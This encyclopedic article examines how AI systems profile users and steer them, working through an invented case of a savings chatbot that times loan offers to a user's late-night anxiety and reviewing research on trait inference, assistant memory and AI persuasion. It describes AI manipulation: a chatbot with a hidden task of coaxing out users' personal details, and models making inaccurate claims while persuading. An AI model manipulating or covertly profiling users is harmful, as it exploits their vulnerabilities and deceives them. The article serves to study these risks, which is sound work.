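# Manipulation of users by AI systems through profiling and steering

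## What it means to profile and steer a user

Many AI systems store information about their users and use it to choose what to show or say to each person. Often the person wants this, as when someone with a nut allergy gets recipes without nuts. But the same methods can steer people toward an outcome that somebody else chose in advance, such as a purchase or another hour on the app. Philosophers, computer scientists and regulators disagree about when such influence is manipulation and, when it is, what makes it wrong.

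### The savings assistant

An invented case illustrates the disagreement. A woman uses a savings assistant, a chatbot with access to her bank account. Several times, around one in the morning, she has asked it whether her rent will clear, so its memory now includes a note that she worries about money late at night. Lenders pay the assistant's operator a commission on each loan she takes. The case has four variants.

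- A: She asks about borrowing, and the assistant openly compares what the available loans would cost her.
- B: At one in the morning, unasked, the assistant shows her a loan offer. Every figure in it is accurate. Nothing on the screen explains why it appears at that hour.
- C: The same offer appears at the same hour, with a notice that she is seeing it now because she tends to worry about money at this time of night.
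- D: On her screen this is identical to B. But nobody chose the timing. Automatic optimisation for sign-ups found it.

Most of the parts already exist, though the timing is invented. *Claude Personal Finance vs. ChatGPT Finances* (Chen, 2026) compares two assistants that both offer to examine a user's bank accounts in detail. LendingTree, an American loan marketplace, launched a plug-in that lets people explore mortgage rates inside a ChatGPT conversation (PYMNTS, *LendingTree Connects ChatGPT Conversations to Its Financial Services Marketplace*, 2026). The owner of the comparison site BestMoney gets over 1% of its finance conversions (roughly, visits that end in a sign-up) from ads in ChatGPT (Constantin, *ChatGPT ads drive over 1% of BestMoney owner’s finance conversions*, 2026). New York regulators want to know who pays when an assistant recommends a credit card (PYMNTS, *New York Regulators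 Examine the Business Behind AI Financial Advice*, 2026).

Existing ad labels would not be enough. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) surveys the first ad formats in AI assistants and finds that platforms have been cautious, labeling sponsored material clearly and mostly keeping it separate from the answer. A user learns from such a label that somebody paid, but not why the ad reached her at one in the morning, which the notice in variant C explains.

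### From profile to steering

A profile is what a system stores or infers about a user and uses to choose what to show or say to them. *What is automated individual decision making and profiling*, guidance from the ICO, the British data protection regulator, describes profiling as analysing someone's personality, behaviour, interests and habits to make predictions or decisions about them. The legal definition it quotes explicitly includes a person's economic situation. In the savings case, the system stores timestamped messages and infers from them that the user worries about money at night.

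The next step is to predict that she is more likely to accept a loan at one in the morning than at noon. The prediction alone does not affect her. Steering begins when a person or an automatic process chooses an output for its predicted effect on what she believes, wants or does. Variants B, C and D all steer her, and the notice in C does not change that.

Personalisation is the broader idea of adapting outputs to a profile, whether or not the aim is to steer. In variant A, the assistant might use her real balance and income to work out what each loan would cost her, and few people would object.

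Steering is not always objectionable. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of software that decides the order of a student's maths exercises. The software is meant to change what students believe about maths and would be useless if it didn't. A student can also ask for that influence, knowing what it is.

The woman in the savings case did not ask, and it is not obvious what she would have said. A preference is a person's ranking of options, and it can differ from what the person clicks on in the moment. Suppose she ranks "no new debt" above "a loan at this rate" at breakfast, but taps Accept at one in the morning. The operator's log records the sign-up but not her ranking, so an operator who counts sign-ups cannot tell her apart from a customer who wanted the loan all along.

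In variant A the assistant addresses her, while in variant B the operator manages her. This contrast draws heavily on the philosopher P. F. Strawson. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, he distinguished our ordinary involvement with other people, in which we resent their ill will, from an "objective" attitude, in which we see someone as needing treatment or management. In A, the assistant gives her costs that she can question, and she can remain unconvinced by the comparison. In B, the operator uses her anxiety to help decide when to show her an advertisement.

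*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) describes this with an image from the philosopher Robert Noggle, in which the influencer handles the other person "like a machine whose levers can be pushed and pulled". An ordinary user who took part in *Computers as Bad Social Actors* (2023), a study of interfaces that imitate social behaviour, said something similar: "We need to treat people as agents, not as input and output". The contrast fits B well enough, since a person at the operator decided to use her anxiety. In variant D, it is much less clear whose attitude is at fault.

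### Recommender systems, language models and reinforcement learning

A recommender system chooses which items to show a user and in what order. The European Union's Digital Services Act, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 1 (Art. 1 — 3) — General Provisions*, defines it broadly as any fully or partly automated system that an online platform uses to suggest or prioritise information. A typical system gathers candidate items, predicts how the user would respond to each, sorts them by that prediction and shows the top of the list. The user's response is then used in the next round of predictions. In the savings app, the candidates at one in the morning might be a loan offer, a budgeting tip and a blank screen. Which one comes first depends on what the designers built the system to predict, and if it ranks by the chance of a commission, the budgeting tip will never come first.

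A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Training on an enormous amount of writing adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions, and developers then train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Most of the model's information about a particular user comes from text in its input: the conversation so far, notes from earlier conversations, and a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions from the operator. The system prompt can determine how openly the model personalises its answers. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of the long-term effects of personalised chatbots, used a prompt that told the model to weave personal details into its answers instead of stating what it knew about the user. The researchers wanted helpful replies, but an operator who wanted variant B could use nearly the same wording.

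In reinforcement learning, a system acts and receives a number called the reward, and training makes the actions that earned more reward more likely. This could produce Variant D if the reward is 1 for a loan sign-up and 0 otherwise, and the system starts by showing offers at all hours to users who often log in late. Suppose 10 of 1,000 offers at noon lead to a sign-up, compared with 30 of 1,000 at one in the morning. The average reward is then 0.01 at noon and 0.03 at night, so training shifts the offers to the night. Nobody wrote a rule about anxious people, and the system needs only login times, not a concept of anxiety.

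Developers also train language models this way, rewarding human approval instead of a sign-up. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, as Carroll and colleagues describe it, developers first fit a reward function to people's judgments of the model's outputs, then train the model to score highly on that function.

### Persuasion, coercion, deception and nudging

Rational persuasion is the least troubling way to change someone's mind. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define it as offering reasons that the other person can think about and evaluate. The savings assistant would be doing this if it pointed out that a loan at 9% could replace her card debt at 24%, because she can check the arithmetic. The word "rational" is needed because some researchers use "persuasion" alone more broadly. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating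 Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, apply it to any influence aimed at a person's beliefs or behaviour, and count manipulation as a harmful subset.

Coercion restricts a person's options until only one rational choice is left, as when an operator freezes a user's account until she signs for a loan. She objects to the freeze, but she knows what is happening and her reasoning is unimpaired.

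Deception works by causing false beliefs. Susser and colleagues imagine someone who wants the house clean and falsely tells their partner that the partner's mother is about to visit. The savings assistant would be deceiving its user if it claimed that the rate expires tonight when it does not. Susser and colleagues, like Carroll and colleagues, treat deception as a special case of manipulation, though Gabriel and colleagues note that some philosophers consider manipulation a kind of deception. True statements can also mislead. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a person who wants to keep you off a plane tells you about recent crashes that really happened. So the accuracy of the figures in variant B counts in its favour but does not rule out manipulation.

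Nudging means deliberately arranging the setting of a choice so that people lean one way, while leaving all the options open. The term comes from Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who wanted to help people choose better. Their best-known example is a cafeteria that puts the healthier food at eye level. A savings app that ticks "move £20 to savings on payday" by default would also be a nudge. There is no consensus on whether nudges are manipulative. Susser and colleagues say that some are, depending on whether the nudge is hidden and whether it exploits a weakness in people's decision-making or helps to correct one. Nutrition labels are not manipulative by that test. They consider the cafeteria layout plausibly manipulative, but add that its benefits might justify it.

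Defenders of nudging argue that some influence is unavoidable. A cafeteria manager must put something at eye level, and a surgeon must describe an operation in terms of either survival or death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) responds with the example of Jones, who is on a crowded subway car on the way to a job interview. He can't avoid bumping into people, and he uses this as cover to shove a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. Some bumping was inevitable, but that does not excuse the shove. This response seems right, and it applies with more force to the loan. The operator has to show an offer at some hour, but unlike the surgeon, it could choose to show nothing.

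Variant B does not fit neatly into any of these categories. The offer contains no falsehood and takes away no option, and the accurate costs it lists are reasons of a sort, but its timing is not a reason for anything. It resembles a nudge, except that the operator's aim is to earn a commission. It may also be exploitation, which Gabriel and colleagues explain as taking unfair advantage of someone's circumstances. In their example, a traveller with plenty of water charges a high price to a person dying of thirst in the desert. Both are better off after the sale, but it is still exploitative. By the same reasoning, the operator cannot defend B merely by showing that the loan helped her. Susser and colleagues raised a similar case in 2019, in which banks aim ads for high-interest loans at financially desperate people.

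*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that current frameworks cannot reliably distinguish between helpful support, legitimate persuasion and manipulation in AI agents, which are systems that take actions on a user's behalf.

### Identifying manipulation and judging it

In an argument about variant B, one person may doubt that it is manipulation while the other wants to know whether it is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls these the identification question (which forms of influence are manipulative?) and the evaluation question (when is manipulation immoral, and why?). The two are easy to confuse because "manipulative" is already an insult in ordinary speech. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), which sets out a taxonomy of emotional manipulation by chatbots, also separates them, with a first stage to determine whether an interaction is manipulation and a later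 one to determine whether it is right or wrong.

Separating the question of whether a system manipulates a user from the question of whether to condemn it allows for more positions. Someone can think that B manipulates the customer but is excusable, for example because the loan replaced a ruinous overdraft. It is also possible to think that C does not manipulate her, since the notice disclosed the timing, and still condemn it for exploiting a frightened customer.

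Whether manipulation is always wrong depends partly on how broadly it is defined. If it includes every influence other than rational persuasion and coercion, then dressing up for a job interview is manipulation, because a smart jacket on one day is hardly evidence of what a person is like the rest of the year. Almost nobody will accept that dressing up is wrong, so either the definition has to be narrower or some manipulation is fine.

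### Four features of manipulation by AI systems

Definitions written for human manipulators are hard to apply to software, because it is unclear what it would mean for a ranking algorithm to want something. Carroll and colleagues describe four features on which possible definitions differ, rather than proposing a single definition.

- Incentives are present when influencing the user would raise the reward that the system receives in training.
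- Intent is present when one can understand the system's behaviour as the result of reasoning or planning about how that behaviour serves some objective, which implies nothing about consciousness or moral status.
- Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is attempting to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences.
- Harm is present, on one account they discuss, when the person would have been better off overall without the system's action.

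The variants show that these features can occur separately. The notice in C makes the steering less covert, but it doesn't change the operator's commission or improve a bad loan. In D the incentive is clear, because the optimiser was rewarded for sign-ups, but no person intended the timing, and whether the optimiser "planned" it depends on what counts as planning. A definition of manipulation that requires a human planner would exclude D. That result is uncomfortable, because the woman sees the same screen at the same hour as in B and may end up with the same loan.

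## What systems infer about their users

In the savings case, the system inferred from the woman's questions about the rent that she worries about money at night, though she never told the assistant this.

That conclusion is part of her profile because the system uses it to choose what to show her. "People borrow more in December" is not part of anyone's profile because it isn't about a particular person. An old chat log that no process uses isn't part of a profile either. A profile can be false, and it doesn't have to be written down.

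### Four kinds of profile information

- Stated information is what the user tells the system, such as "my rent is due on Friday".
- Behavioural information is what a record of her actions shows, for example that she opened the app after midnight on four nights this month.
- Inferred information is a conclusion that goes beyond what she said and did, such as that she worries about money at night.
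- Internal information exists only in a language model's calculations while it processes a conversation, and leaves no entry in any database.

*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) describes how a system infers information about a user by first extracting facts from the user's messages, then drawing conclusions from those facts. In the paper's example, a user asking for help with a sick-leave note mentions that she woke up with a fever again and that she can still send a client some work that night. The system concludes, with 78% confidence, that she may feel under pressure to work while ill. She can check the extracted facts against her own messages, but the conclusion could be wrong even if every fact is right.

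A language model turns the text of a conversation into long lists of internal numbers and computes its next word from them. If those numbers differ depending on whether the writer seems young or old, and the reply differs accordingly, the model has used a profile of the user. Nobody could find this profile on a settings page or delete it. It lasts only as long as the conversation, but the same cues can produce it again the next day.

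### From likes to a choice of advertisement

*Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013), the classic demonstration of trait inference, predates modern chatbots. It examined the Facebook Likes of 58,466 American volunteers. Likes are clicks that show approval of a page, band or product. Many of the volunteers had also taken personality tests or answered surveys.

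The researchers began with a huge table that had a row for each person and a column for each of 55,814 Likes, with a 1 where the person had clicked and a 0 elsewhere. They compressed it with singular-value decomposition, a technique that finds columns which tend to go together, until 100 numbers summarised each person's tastes. Then they fitted a formula for each trait. For age it was:

age = α + β₁C₁ + β₂C₂ + … + β₁₀₀C₁₀₀

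The Cs are one person's 100 numbers, and α and the βs are weights that the researchers fitted using data from people whose age they knew. They tested the formula on people left out of the fitting. For traits with two values, such as Democrat or Republican, a similar formula gave a probability.

The predictions rely on correlations and require no theory of personality. Liking curly fries, for example, was among the best predictors of high intelligence, for no obvious reason. Avoiding Likes that openly revealed a trait would not have protected people, because fewer than 5% of the users whom the researchers classed as gay had liked anything explicitly gay.

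Given one random person from each group, the model could tell which was which 95% of the time for Black and white Americans, 85% for Democrats and Republicans, and 88% for gay and straight men. These percentages don't show how often the model would be right when it labels a single person. Only 4.3% of the men in the sample counted as gay. A cut-off that caught 80% of them and wrongly flagged 20% of the others, which is roughly what the 88% figure allows, would give about 34 correct flags and 191 wrong ones per 1,000 men.

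Personality was harder to predict. The correlation between predicted and tested scores, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, was 0.43 for openness to experience and 0.17 for satisfaction with life. Later work gave similar results. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* summarises a meta-analysis by Azucar and colleagues that found correlations between 0.29 and 0.40 for the five main personality traits. Income is about as predictable. In *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles*, Matz, Menges and colleagues (2019) used the Likes and status updates of 2,623 Americans and reached a correlation of 0.43, which accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in income.

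Finally, the system uses the score to choose an output. Kosinski and colleagues suggested that an insurance advertisement might emphasise security to users who score as anxious and threats to users who score as calm. This requires only a cut-off score and two versions of the advertisement.

### Inference from ordinary text

Kosinski's method required data from thousands of people with known traits before it could score anyone. A language model can skip that stage because its training text already contains many associations between what people write and who they are. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who complains online about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work. GPT-4 inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers make that manoeuvre.

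Staab and colleagues gave nine models the comments from 520 Reddit profiles and asked them to infer eight attributes, including age, location and income. GPT-4's first guess was right for 85.5% of the attributes, ranging from 97.8% for sex down to 62.5% for income. The researchers estimated that using the model cost a hundredth as much as human labelling. They counted a guess as right if it matched the label they had assigned by hand after reading the profile, so a user who lied about living in Melbourne could have fooled both the model and the researchers. Removing personal details gave little protection, as GPT-4 still got about 55% of locations right after an anonymising tool had deleted every place name it detected.

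The researchers also built a chatbot whose hidden task was to steer a friendly conversation towards revealing the user's age, sex and place of residence. The users were all simulated and instructed not to reveal these facts, but the chatbot still guessed correctly 59.2% of the time.

A better test compares a model's guesses about real people with what those people report about themselves. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which people described themselves, then had Llama 3.3, a model that anyone can download, guess each person's demographics from the rest. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket. The first 5% of a person's history contained most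 of the signal for country and gender.

The mistakes followed stereotypes. The model tended to assume that users who discussed technical topics were men and that users who wrote fluent English were American. It classified half of the women as men and did not correctly identify any user aged 45 or over. The model therefore exposes personal details about users who fit its assumptions and profiles other users incorrectly.

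Personality remains difficult to infer from conversation. Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, gave three models transcripts from a set of 555 interviews about people's recent emotional and social experiences. The correlation between the models' scores and the interviewees' own questionnaire answers never exceeded 0.27, which is lower than the correlation achieved for openness using Facebook Likes in 2013. The one model they ran more than once gave similar scores each time, so its consistency is not evidence of accuracy. Newer models may do better, and the questionnaire, which had only ten items, is an imprecise measure.

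*GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a profiler that reached 86.7% accuracy on synthetic data and 84.6% on the PANDORA dataset. It links over 98% of its predictions to specific posts, so a user could in principle edit the few posts that reveal an attribute. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that cut the accuracy of such inference on open-source models from around 50% to below 5%. The defence protects text that people post online, though, and would do little for the woman in the savings case, whose operator receives her messages as she types them.

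### What assistants remember

Memory lets an assistant carry a profile from one conversation to the next. According to Monteiro and colleagues, ChatGPT's saved memories are short notes that paraphrase something from a conversation, which the user can read and delete. The system later gives stored notes to the model as extra context. In 2026 OpenAI announced an upgrade called "dreaming", saying that a background process learns from many conversations and keeps a combined memory up to date (quoted in Zaman and Hoque, 2026, *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*).

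Zaman and Hoque examined the older saved memories of the same 1,057 people. OpenAI's documentation had described the feature as user-directed, but over 95% of the entries followed a message with no explicit request to remember anything. The researchers searched for phrases such as "remember this" in several languages and allowed for misspellings. They would have missed requests in unusual words, but 95% is far too high for missed requests to be a likely explanation. Users may still welcome entries they didn't request.

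About a fifth of the conversations contained personal health information. The notes tended to record passing symptoms as lasting diagnoses. The same could easily happen with money if "worried about rent in March" became "financially anxious" and stayed in the profile after a pay rise.

### Fabricated profiles

A model's output can include claims about the user that have no basis. *The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, August 2026) reports a test of 12 models on 150 invented personas, with no real users. Each persona had 15 attributes, but the models received only three casual statements, for instance that the user was a software engineer, had been rock climbing and owned a cat. The models then did six tasks, such as choosing a birthday gift, writing a dating profile and describing the user's home.

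Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, sorted the resulting 143,616 claims about the personas. It accepted claims that restated the evidence or went one sensible step beyond it, and counted stereotypes and inventions as "over-inference". Over-inference made up between 35% and 49% of each tested model's claims, and 41.6% on average. A human who checked 400 of the claims without seeing Claude's labels agreed with it 95% of the time on whether a claim was acceptable or an over-inference.

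An unsupported claim may still be true, since the engineer may really live in a minimalist flat. The rate also depends heavily on the task. It was 27% for the gift and 57.8% for the home, and a model can hardly describe a home it knows nothing about without making things up. The models were much more careful when the researchers asked them to list what they could infer than when they were writing something personal. The judge found only 0.7% to 4.6% of the listed inferences incorrect.

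A smaller pilot came closer to real memory. Over eight rounds of conversation with two personas, the average number of inferred attributes in GPT-5.5's memory grew from 18.5 to 125. This growth is unsurprising because the models were instructed to keep earlier entries unless a new message contradicted them. More worryingly, GPT-5.5 also kept contradicted entries, such as "urban professional lifestyle" for a persona who later described visiting a big city for fun for the first time.

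### Inferring a profile in order to persuade

*Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du and colleagues, June 2026) tested whether models could influence simulated "clients" in debates, counselling sessions and everyday requests. The model DeepSeek-v3.2 played each client from a written profile that the persuading model could not see, and also scored the results on nine-point scales. Five real people took part in a check on the debates. The persuader's scores against them correlated at 0.45 to 0.50 with its scores against simulated versions of them, which is moderate support for using simulations.

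The researchers then trained a small model to act as a profile analyser. It reads the dialogue so far and fills in a form with fields such as occupation, education and speaking style. Its reward in training was:

r = r_sim + 0.1 × r_format

The first term is the average similarity between the analyser's answers and the client's true profile, and the second rewards a correctly completed form. On new debates the analyser scored 55 out of 100 for similarity, compared with 45 before training and 52 for the best untrained model. That score is less impressive than it sounds, because even profiles chosen to be as unlike the client as possible scored between 43 and 48. Still, effect scores rose by 9.1% on average when the persuaders had the analyser's guesses, perhaps because a few relevant details matter more than a complete profile.

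### Steering with a false profile

Han and colleagues also gave two persuaders those deliberately mismatched profiles. One persuader's average effect score fell from 4.05 to 3.74 and the other's rose from 4.47 to 4.56. Both did slightly better in debates and worse with everyday requests. A false profile therefore seems to work poorly for persuading a particular person, at least a simulated one. The gain in debates may have come only from having some audience in mind rather than none.

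But steering does not require accuracy about each person. In the earlier example, loan offers at one in the morning led to three times as many sign-ups as offers at noon. Suppose the system marks all late-night users as anxious about money. Even if most of them are night-shift workers or insomniacs, the operator still gets the extra sign-ups. A false profile can also affect what people don't see. If the system wrongly marks a user as short of money, that user may get loan offers where others get savings tips.

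### The attentive friend

Suppose the woman texts a friend about her rent at one in the morning, and he realises that she worries at night but keeps it to himself. Hardly anyone would think he had wronged her. If a system infers the same thing from the same messages, and nobody ever uses the inference, it is not obvious that anything worse has happened.

Many users seem comfortable with inference itself. Monteiro and colleagues showed 18 regular ChatGPT users 215 inferences in total, drawn from the users' own chat histories. Participants rated their comfort at about 4 out of 5 on average, and one compared the experience to reading a journal. Still, 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. People who volunteer to have their chats analysed are also probably less concerned about privacy than most.

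Comfort was 1.74 for inferences that felt both intrusive and surprising, compared with 3.17 for those that felt intrusive but expected. Participants who found an inference both intrusive and surprising objected mainly to how the system could have known. The friend's inference is less surprising, because she knows what he has seen and roughly how he thinks, whereas nobody expects a Like for curly fries to reveal anything. A friend who ran her Likes through a regression to find out whether she was gay would also be prying, even if he told no one. An operator that profiles every user by design seems more like him than like the friend who happened to notice. But prying arguably requires a person who is curious about her, and there may be no such person in the operator's case.

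Other differences concern what happens after the inference is made. Average comfort was 3.75 when the AI platform used an inference, but 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for outside services that act on the user's behalf. This fits the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's view that privacy depends on whether information stays within the context in which someone shared it. But a friend who sold his observations to a lender would also do wrong, so these figures do not show that the inference itself is worse when a machine makes it.

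Leaving aside whether prediction is disrespectful in itself, the disagreement is about whether people have a claim over the conclusions that others draw about them, or only over what others do with those conclusions. The first view seems too strict, because a friend who silently guessed something about someone would have to justify the guess. Under the second view, a company could infer the sexual orientation of millions of people who had chosen not to reveal it, and this would not wrong any of them until somebody used the information.

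## Whether a profile makes influence stronger

Since 2017, researchers have tested many thousands of people to see whether profiling them makes attempts to influence them more effective. They still disagree about how much a profile adds, partly because the best-known numbers measure different things.

### Three quantities

In the earlier loan example, 10 of 1,000 offers at noon led to a sign-up, compared with 30 of 1,000 at one in the morning. Suppose 5 of every 1,000 similar customers would have taken out a loan without seeing an offer.

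On these numbers, the night-time offer produced 25 more loans per 1,000 customers than no offer, which measures its total effect. The noon offer was the same but did not use the profile, so comparing the two offers shows how much personalisation added. The profile accounts for 20 of the 25 extra loans. Without this second comparison, an experimenter could not tell how much of the effect came from the profile and how much from the offer itself.

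An experiment can measure how much of the influence was manipulation only after someone decides which feature of the influence is objectionable, such as a false claim or the choice of hour. It can then compare offers with and without that feature. If the timing makes the offer manipulative, manipulation produced 20 loans, and otherwise it produced none.

Personalisation can make a message much more persuasive without making it manipulative. A doctor who explains a vaccine in terms of the patient's own asthma will probably convince more people than a leaflet does, because she gives them a better reason. A system can also manipulate people without a profile, by telling everyone the same lie. In Google DeepMind's manipulation study, Akbulut and colleagues measure manipulative cues separately from changes in belief.

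### Adverts matched to personality

In *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (2017), Matz, Kosinski, Nave and Stillwell made the best-known case that profiles make influence stronger. They ran three Facebook advertising campaigns, which reached over 3.5 million people. Facebook did not let advertisers select users by personality, so the researchers targeted people who had Liked pages associated with high or low extraversion or openness to experience. Adverts matched to their audience's personality got up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than mismatched or unpersonalised ones.

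Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018) objected in *Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity* that the designs did not adequately control for other differences between the people who saw each advert. An advertiser on Facebook chooses an audience, but, as *The A-B Test Deception* explains, the platform's algorithm delivers each advert to its own optimised mix of users within that audience. If keen shoppers tend to click on the party-themed advert, the algorithm shows it to more of them, and the extra sales may be due to who saw the advert rather than its wording.

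Matz and colleagues accepted in their *Reply to Eckles et al* that such algorithms can threaten field studies in general, but considered them unlikely to explain this pattern of results. The reply is partly convincing, because when researchers show both adverts to both personality groups, an algorithm that sends one advert to people who are more likely to buy raises that advert's sales in both groups, which gives matching no advantage. But the algorithm can choose differently for each advert and audience. It could send the outgoing advert to the extraverts most likely to buy and the quiet one to the introverts most likely to buy, and the results would look the same as a benefit of matching.

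Analyses in a later field study, *Ad-based social media interventions increase belief accuracy and generate pro-social opinions*, suggest that Meta, Facebook's owner, also did not distribute the adverts at random. *Independently testing prosocial interventions*, which collects advice from 31 researchers, mentions assigning adverts by geographical district as one way to avoid this problem. The 2017 campaigns are still valuable because they recorded real purchases, but they are weak evidence for the size of the effect.

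In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,788 people for surveys instead of using the platform. They asked OpenAI's models to write, for example, one iPhone advert for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic" and another for someone "reserved and quiet". Extraverts tended to prefer the first. But they might have preferred it only because the second put them off, in which case an untailored advert would have worked just as well.

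Only the last of their studies compared personalised adverts with generic ones. Earlier surveys had measured the personalities of its 297 participants, and ChatGPT wrote each person an advert aimed at their most unusual trait. People who stood out for low conscientiousness, for example, read about a weekend in Rome with no need for "schedules and plans". Among the first adverts people saw, those who read the personalised Rome advert said they would pay $117 more than those who read the generic one, on a scale up to $2,000. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects compatible with the data, ran from almost zero to about twice that amount. When the same people rated both versions, the gap was $58. The gain for a pair of Nike sneakers was about $5, which could easily have been chance.

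### Debates with GPT-4

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, 2025) had 900 Americans join ten-minute online debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant faced either another participant or GPT-4. In half of the debates of each kind, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

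In a much-quoted result, GPT-4 with personal data raised the odds of greater agreement with the opponent by 81.2%, compared with debates against a human who had no personal data. That figure combines the effect of a machine opponent with the effect of a profile. GPT-4 without the data raised the odds by 21.9% over the same human baseline, with an interval from −16.2% to +77.3%, so it may have been no more persuasive than a person. Humans who received the data were slightly less persuasive than humans who didn't, though that difference could also be due to chance.

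Dividing the result for GPT-4 with the data by the result for GPT-4 without it gives the effect of the profile, 1.812 / 1.219 ≈ 1.49, or a rise in odds of about 49%. The original article reported this difference as statistically significant (P = 0.04). In September 2026, Salvi and colleagues published an *Author Correction* that fixed a calculation error and put the figure at 48.7%, with P = 0.07 and an interval from −2.9% to +127.6%. They now state that this comparison alone cannot establish that personalisation helped. With 150 debates in each group, the experiment was too small to distinguish a large benefit from none, so the result doesn't show that the profile was useless either.

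Odds are also easy to misread. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. Suppose a person has a 40% chance of ending a debate above a given level of agreement:

odds before = 0.40 / 0.60 = 0.667

odds after = 0.667 × 1.812 = 1.208

probability after = 1.208 / (1 + 1.208) = 0.547

Multiplying the odds by 1.812 raises a 40% chance to about 55%. Multiplying the probability instead would wrongly give 72%. The same mistake would turn a 70% chance into an impossible 127%, when the correct figure is 81%. For the profile alone, a 48.7% rise in the odds takes a 40% chance to about 50%, with an interval from 39% to 60%.

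*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) makes both mistakes when it describes the result as an 81.2% increase in the "probability of persuasion with personalization". It also cites a "64.4% success rate" for GPT-4, which is the same result converted from odds to a probability (1.812 / 2.812 = 0.644). This means that the personalised GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human in 64.4% of the cases where the two differed, not that it persuaded 64.4% of people.

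The shifts in opinion were small. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier version of the paper with 820 participants, people who debated the personalised GPT-4 moved 0.14 points towards its position on the five-point scale. People who debated another human moved 0.22 points away from their opponent's position, perhaps because they had spent the opening minutes arguing for their assigned side.

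### Personalisation compared with information

The strongest evidence on the added effect of a profile comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025). In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked about one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after, and a control group had no persuasive conversation.

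The researchers tried three kinds of personalisation. In the simplest, the model received the participant's starting opinion and a written explanation of it. In the second, they also trained models on conversations labelled with such information and nine demographic and political details. In the third, the system generated several possible replies and sent the one that a separate model, using all of this data, predicted would persuade that participant most. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.64, and no method added more than one point. The average condition moved people by 9.4 points, so personalisation accounted for less than a twentieth of the total.

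Other changes mattered more:

| Change | Compared with | Extra movement, in points |
|---|---|---|
| A conversation with GPT-4o | A 200-word message written by GPT-4o | 2.94 |
| Picking each reply by its predicted persuasiveness, in open models | The same models without this step | 2.32 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | An instruction only to be as persuasive as possible | 2.29 |
| Ten times as much computation in training | The smaller amount | 1.59 |
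| Information about the user | No such information | 0.43 |

The instruction to use facts was more persuasive than several techniques from psychology. Moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values, did worse than the plain instruction to be persuasive. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. This is a correlation, because the researchers randomly assigned the instructions but not the number of claims.

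The facts that the models offered were often wrong, even though offering facts sounds like rational persuasion. When instructed to use information, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made over 25 checkable claims per conversation, and only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Few people could examine 25 claims in a conversation that typically lasted nine minutes. Any manipulation in these experiments probably had more to do with the false claims than with the profiles.

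Hackenburg and colleagues explicitly told one model to make up information, and its persuasiveness did not rise. But the instruction increased the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test of whether falsehoods make a model more persuasive.

### Trials from 2026

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) extends the comparison with humans from ordinary participants to experts, and *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) extends the evidence from opinions to actions. Both results concern how persuasive AI is, but they don't help settle whether a profile makes it more persuasive, because a model that beats an expert may do so with or without one.

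*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) compared generic appeals for donations with personalised ones and with falsely personalised ones, which addressed a different sort of person from the reader. Personalised appeals raised more money than generic ones in the second of its two studies but not in the first. Falsely personalised appeals did consistently worse than both. The paper attributes this to readers noticing that the message was meant for somebody else and finding it less relevant than a neutral one.

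Mismatching therefore makes a message less persuasive in itself, so any study that compares matched messages with mismatched ones will overstate what a profile adds. Most of the 2024 studies by Matz and colleagues make this comparison. Real people also seem to react worse to mismatching than the simulated clients in Ψ-Bench did, since those clients were sometimes easier to persuade when the persuader had a false profile.

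Dalmiere and colleagues gave 835 Americans texts on ten divisive political questions. They personalised every text that a model wrote, so their trial cannot isolate the effect of personalisation. It does show that personalisation is not enough to make a text persuasive, because GPT-4's personalised texts changed people's views no more than a neutral text did.

### Why the findings conflict

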